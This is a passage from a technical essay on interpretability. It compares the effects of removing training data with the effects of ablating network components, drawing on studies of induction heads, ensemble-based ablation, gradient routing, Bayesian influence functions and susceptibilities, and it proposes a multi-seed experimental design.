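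The fixed-seed design comes closest to measuring both effects on one object, but the two interventions still differ because only retraining lets the network learn the same thing from other data.

For example, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, studied induction heads, which are attention heads that help a language model continue repeated sequences, such as by making "B" more likely after "A B … A". They scored about a million training sequences for a 14-million-parameter Pythia model, using influence functions restricted to the weights of one head. They then repeated the training with the same seed and data order but masked the gradients of the 100,000 highest-scoring sequences.

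In this model and in three others with up to 160 million parameters, removing the influential sequences delayed or weakened the heads. Removing the same number of random sequences made almost no difference. The influential sequences were often highly repetitive, such as LaTeX or XML code. But with more training, the heads reached similar strength with or without the influential sequences. When Chen, Luo and Pan masked 95% of the sequences in one stretch of training, the smallest model's induction score still rose.

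The data effect therefore depends on when it is measured. It is large while the heads are forming and close to zero later, because the network also learns to continue repetitions from much of the remaining text. Disabling finished induction heads can still impair the model. Chen, Luo and Pan cite work by Crosbie and Shutova in which doing so made models worse at learning from examples in the prompt. A near-zero data effect and a large component effect can thus both be correct, and the near-zero data effect does not show that the component formed independently of the data.

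The reverse can happen with redundant components, such as the two edge-detecting filters in the previous section. Disabling either filter alone changes nothing, but if both developed from the same photographs, training without those photographs may remove both.

Retraining can also move a function to another component. In the model with 160 million parameters, the induction score of one head fell by 0.26 after an intervention, and other heads seemed to take over its role. This doesn't affect the fixed-seed design if the researcher disables components only in the original network. To also disable "the same" component in the retrained network, the researcher would have to match components between the two networks, even though the seed hasn't changed.

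### Ablation produces unusual signals

Shah and colleagues warn that an ablation partly measures the network's response to signals outside their usual range, and this is still true when the seed is fixed. For this reason, *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, treats a large drop in performance after setting heads to zero as evidence that the model depends on them, but not as an accurate measure of their contribution.

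*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) compares several replacement values for randomly chosen neurons in two language models, OPT 1.3B and Mistral 7B. Replacing a neuron's signal with the value at the peak of its usual distribution did the least damage, and using the mean or zero did only slightly more. Randomly resampled values did far more damage, so using them would make the same neurons seem much more important.

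In other cases, the replacement value makes little difference. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), setting five selected heads of Llama-3.1-8B to zero caused a 40.6% drop on mathematical word problems, while replacing their outputs with averages caused a 36.3% drop. The standard deviations across four samples of test questions were 6.8 and 5.9, so these results are hard to tell apart. Disabling five random heads caused a drop of only 6.0%. Trying several replacement values is a useful check before comparing an ablation with retraining, because if the results agree, the effect is less likely to come from an unusual signal introduced by one of those values.

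### The interventions have no common unit

Suppose that removing 500 of the 50,000 training images lowers a network's margin by 0.3, and disabling 231 of its 2,306 filters lowers it by 0.6. Both changes are in units of the margin, so one can say that this ablation had twice the effect of this removal. It doesn't follow that the output depends more on filters than on images, because the answer changes with the unit:

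| Unit | Effect of images | Effect of filters | Larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole intervention | 0.3 | 0.6 | Filters, by a factor of 2 |
| 1% of the images or filters | 0.3 | 0.06 | Images, by a factor of 5 |
| One image or filter | 0.0006 | 0.0026 | Filters, by a factor of about 4 |

There is no natural way to say how many images are equivalent to one filter. Splitting a large filter into several smaller ones, or adding near-copies of the images, would change the figures in the last two rows without necessarily changing what the network does. These figures also depend on the assumption that the effect grows in proportion to the number of images or filters removed, which may not hold when they interact.

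Correlations avoid the problem because they don't depend on units. But they only measure how well a method predicts which data removals have larger effects than other data removals, or which ablations have larger effects than other ablations, so they can't be used to tell whether the data removals have larger effects than the ablations.

### An ensemble in which ablation removes data

Dai and Gifford (2024), in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, built models in which disabling components removes the influence of training data. They worked with diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. They trained an ensemble of networks, usually 22, on different but overlapping parts of the dataset and averaged the networks' outputs at each step. To remove a picture's influence, they dropped every network trained on it and averaged the rest.

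The difficulty is to remove one picture in this way without completely removing another. Dai and Gifford give each data source, which can be a single picture or a group of pictures such as one artist's work, a code made of zeros and ones. Network j trains on the source if digit j is 1. The codes are all different but contain equally many ones. With four networks and two ones per code, there are six codes:

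1100, 1010, 1001, 0110, 0101, 0011.

Dropping networks 1 and 2 removes the source with code 1100. Each of the other five sources keeps at least one network that trained on it. The same holds for ensembles of any size if all codes have the same number of ones, because any two different codes then each have a one where the other has a zero. With 22 networks and eleven ones per code, up to 705,432 sources can each have their own code.

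The networks that remain after such an ablation never trained on the removed source. Training them from scratch on a dataset without it, with the same seeds and batches, would give the same weights. For these networks, ablation and retraining therefore give the same output, and the differences described above disappear. The remaining networks had the chance to learn from other data throughout training. Each still works as it did in training, so the ablation doesn't overwrite any signals inside them. No exchange rate is necessary because disabling the components is the same intervention as removing the data.

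This equality doesn't extend to a new, full-sized ensemble trained without the source. If each code has eleven ones, the ablation drops half of the 22 networks, and every other source loses about half of the networks trained on it. These losses alone may change the generated image. One possible control is to drop eleven networks that don't match any source's code, which would show how much an image changes just from shrinking the ensemble.

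Dai and Gifford compared ablation with ordinary retraining, but only indirectly. They trained an ensemble of 16 networks on 384 small pictures. Separately, they trained a single model on all 384 pictures and retrained it once without each picture. To keep the retrained models comparable, they fixed the initial weights and the batches, and replaced the missing picture with a black image. For each of 1,024 generated images, they checked whether the eight most influential training pictures included any of the eight most similar ones. They did for 272 images with ablation and 283 with retraining, compared with about 159 expected by chance.

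The similar counts don't show that ablation and retraining identified the same pictures, because the two procedures used different models and different generated images. Visual similarity is also a poor measure of accuracy, because a derivative-based approximation to the ablation gave 838 matches, far more than the ablation itself. Dai and Gifford therefore treat the comparison as a sign that the two approaches behave alike, not as a test of which is more accurate.

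Most models are not ensembles of this kind, but developers can train a single network with a similar aim. *Gradient Routing* (2024) uses masks during training to steer what a network learns from chosen texts into a known region, which the researchers later delete. They tested this on a language model with 28 million parameters against several alternatives, including retraining from scratch on filtered data. Deleting the region may not remove everything the network learned from those texts, because the method does not block updates to some of the other weights, as *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) points out.

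That paper also compares several such methods with data filtering for removing knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. The model trained with gradient routing learned much more slowly, and its final loss was roughly what a model trained on lightly filtered data reached after 20% of training. Building a network so that ablation imitates data removal can therefore produce a worse network than ordinary training.

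### Bayesian influence functions and susceptibilities

Another approach replaces both retraining and ablation with small random changes to one trained network. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, sample many sets of weights close to the trained weights w*. The probability density of the weights w is proportional to

exp(−L(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²),

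where L is the total training loss and γ controls how close the samples stay to w*. The influence of training example k on a quantity φ, such as the loss on a test example, is

−Cov(ℓₖ, φ),

where ℓₖ is the loss on example k and the covariance is across the sampled networks.

This formula needs no retraining because giving an example more weight makes networks with a low loss on it more probable. Suppose three equally likely sampled networks have losses of 1, 2 and 3 on the training example and the same losses on the test example. The covariance is 0.67 and the influence is −0.67. More weight on the training example makes the network with a loss of 1 on both examples more probable, so the expected test loss falls.

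Kreer and colleagues describe their method as a special case of distributional attribution that measures the shift in the mean. But their distribution covers networks near one trained network, and different training seeds can produce networks that are far apart. In the two-rule example, we would learn little about the networks that learned B by sampling near one that learned A. To a first approximation, the method gives the same result as an influence function with damping. Its LDS on CIFAR-10 matched EK-FAC's within the margin of error, but it did worse than EK-FAC on a fine-tuned Pythia model with 14 million parameters.

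Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, use the same kind of covariance for components. Instead of the loss on a test example, φ is now the rise in the overall loss when only the weights of one component vary. Instead of a single example's loss, they use ΔL, the difference that a small shift in the training data would make to the loss, for instance by including more computer code. The component's susceptibility to the shift is

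−Cov(φ, ΔL).

A large susceptibility, positive or negative, means the component is sensitive to this change in the data. Baker and colleagues point out that Bayesian influence functions are a special case of susceptibilities, in which φ is the loss on a test example. The same formula can therefore describe how data affect both an output and a component.

Susceptibilities don't put data effects and ablation effects on one scale, because a susceptibility isn't the effect of disabling the component. Baker and colleagues compared susceptibilities for individual tokens with the change in loss after setting a head to zero, and found a negligible correlation for the two heads and two kinds of text they plotted. The size of a susceptibility also depends on what counts as one unit of change in the data. Multiplying that unit by κ multiplies the susceptibility by κ, so Baker and colleagues warn against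 reading much into the relative sizes for different data shifts.

Patterns of susceptibility may be more stable across seeds than the sizes of the susceptibilities. Baker and colleagues looked for such patterns in a small language model with 16 attention heads, using principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in which a set of measurements varies. The second direction separated the heads involved in continuing repeated sequences from the rest in all four networks they trained with different seeds. However, it accounted for only 1.83% of the variance in the model's first layer and 0.39% in the second.

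In *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), susceptibilities for a Pythia model with 14 million parameters form 510 interpretable clusters. The clusters stayed coherent in susceptibilities recomputed with models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Patterning* (2026) uses susceptibilities in reverse, solving for a change in the data that should produce a desired change in the components. Susceptibilities thus relate data to components, but they can't show which has the larger effect on an output.

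### Measuring both effects on the same networks

No published study seems to measure the effects of data removal and of ablation on the same networks over several training seeds, though one could be easy to miss because the two literatures are separate. Chen, Luo and Pan changed the training data and measured how strongly the heads performed their role, but their main experiments don't compare the effect of removing the data with the effect of disabling the heads. Dai and Gifford compared ablation with retraining on different models.

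Research on machine unlearning, which tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data, shows why several seeds are necessary. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) tests unlearning methods on versions of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct trained with five different seeds. For some methods, the results for individual seeds covered nearly the whole possible range, so a comparison based on one training run could have made the same method look excellent or useless.

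The missing study would need four outputs for each seed: F(S, ξ, 0), F(S, ξ, a), F(S′, ξ, 0) and F(S′, ξ, a). In other words, the researchers would train with and without the chosen data, and measure each network with and without the chosen component. These outputs give the data effect, the component effect and a third quantity, the interaction:

[F(S, ξ, 0) − F(S, ξ, a)] − [F(S′, ξ, 0) − F(S′, ξ, a)].

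The interaction is the part of the component's effect that depends on the data. It can distinguish cases in which the other two effects are identical:

| | All data, intact | All data, component disabled | Data removed, intact | Data removed, component disabled | Data effect | Component effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data work through the component | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
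| Data and component act separately | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The top row is the network that learned rule A. Its data and component effects overlap completely, because without the data the ablation has nothing to remove. In the bottom row, the data and the component each add 1 to the output by separate routes. No common scale for the two effects could reveal this difference, because each effect is 1 in both rows.

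Such a study is feasible for small models. Chen, Luo and Pan trained and evaluated models of four sizes in about 800 GPU hours in total. The ten seeds that van der Wal and colleagues trained at each size could serve as the networks trained on the full data. Researchers would still have to retrain each seed without the chosen data and find the corresponding component in every retrained network.
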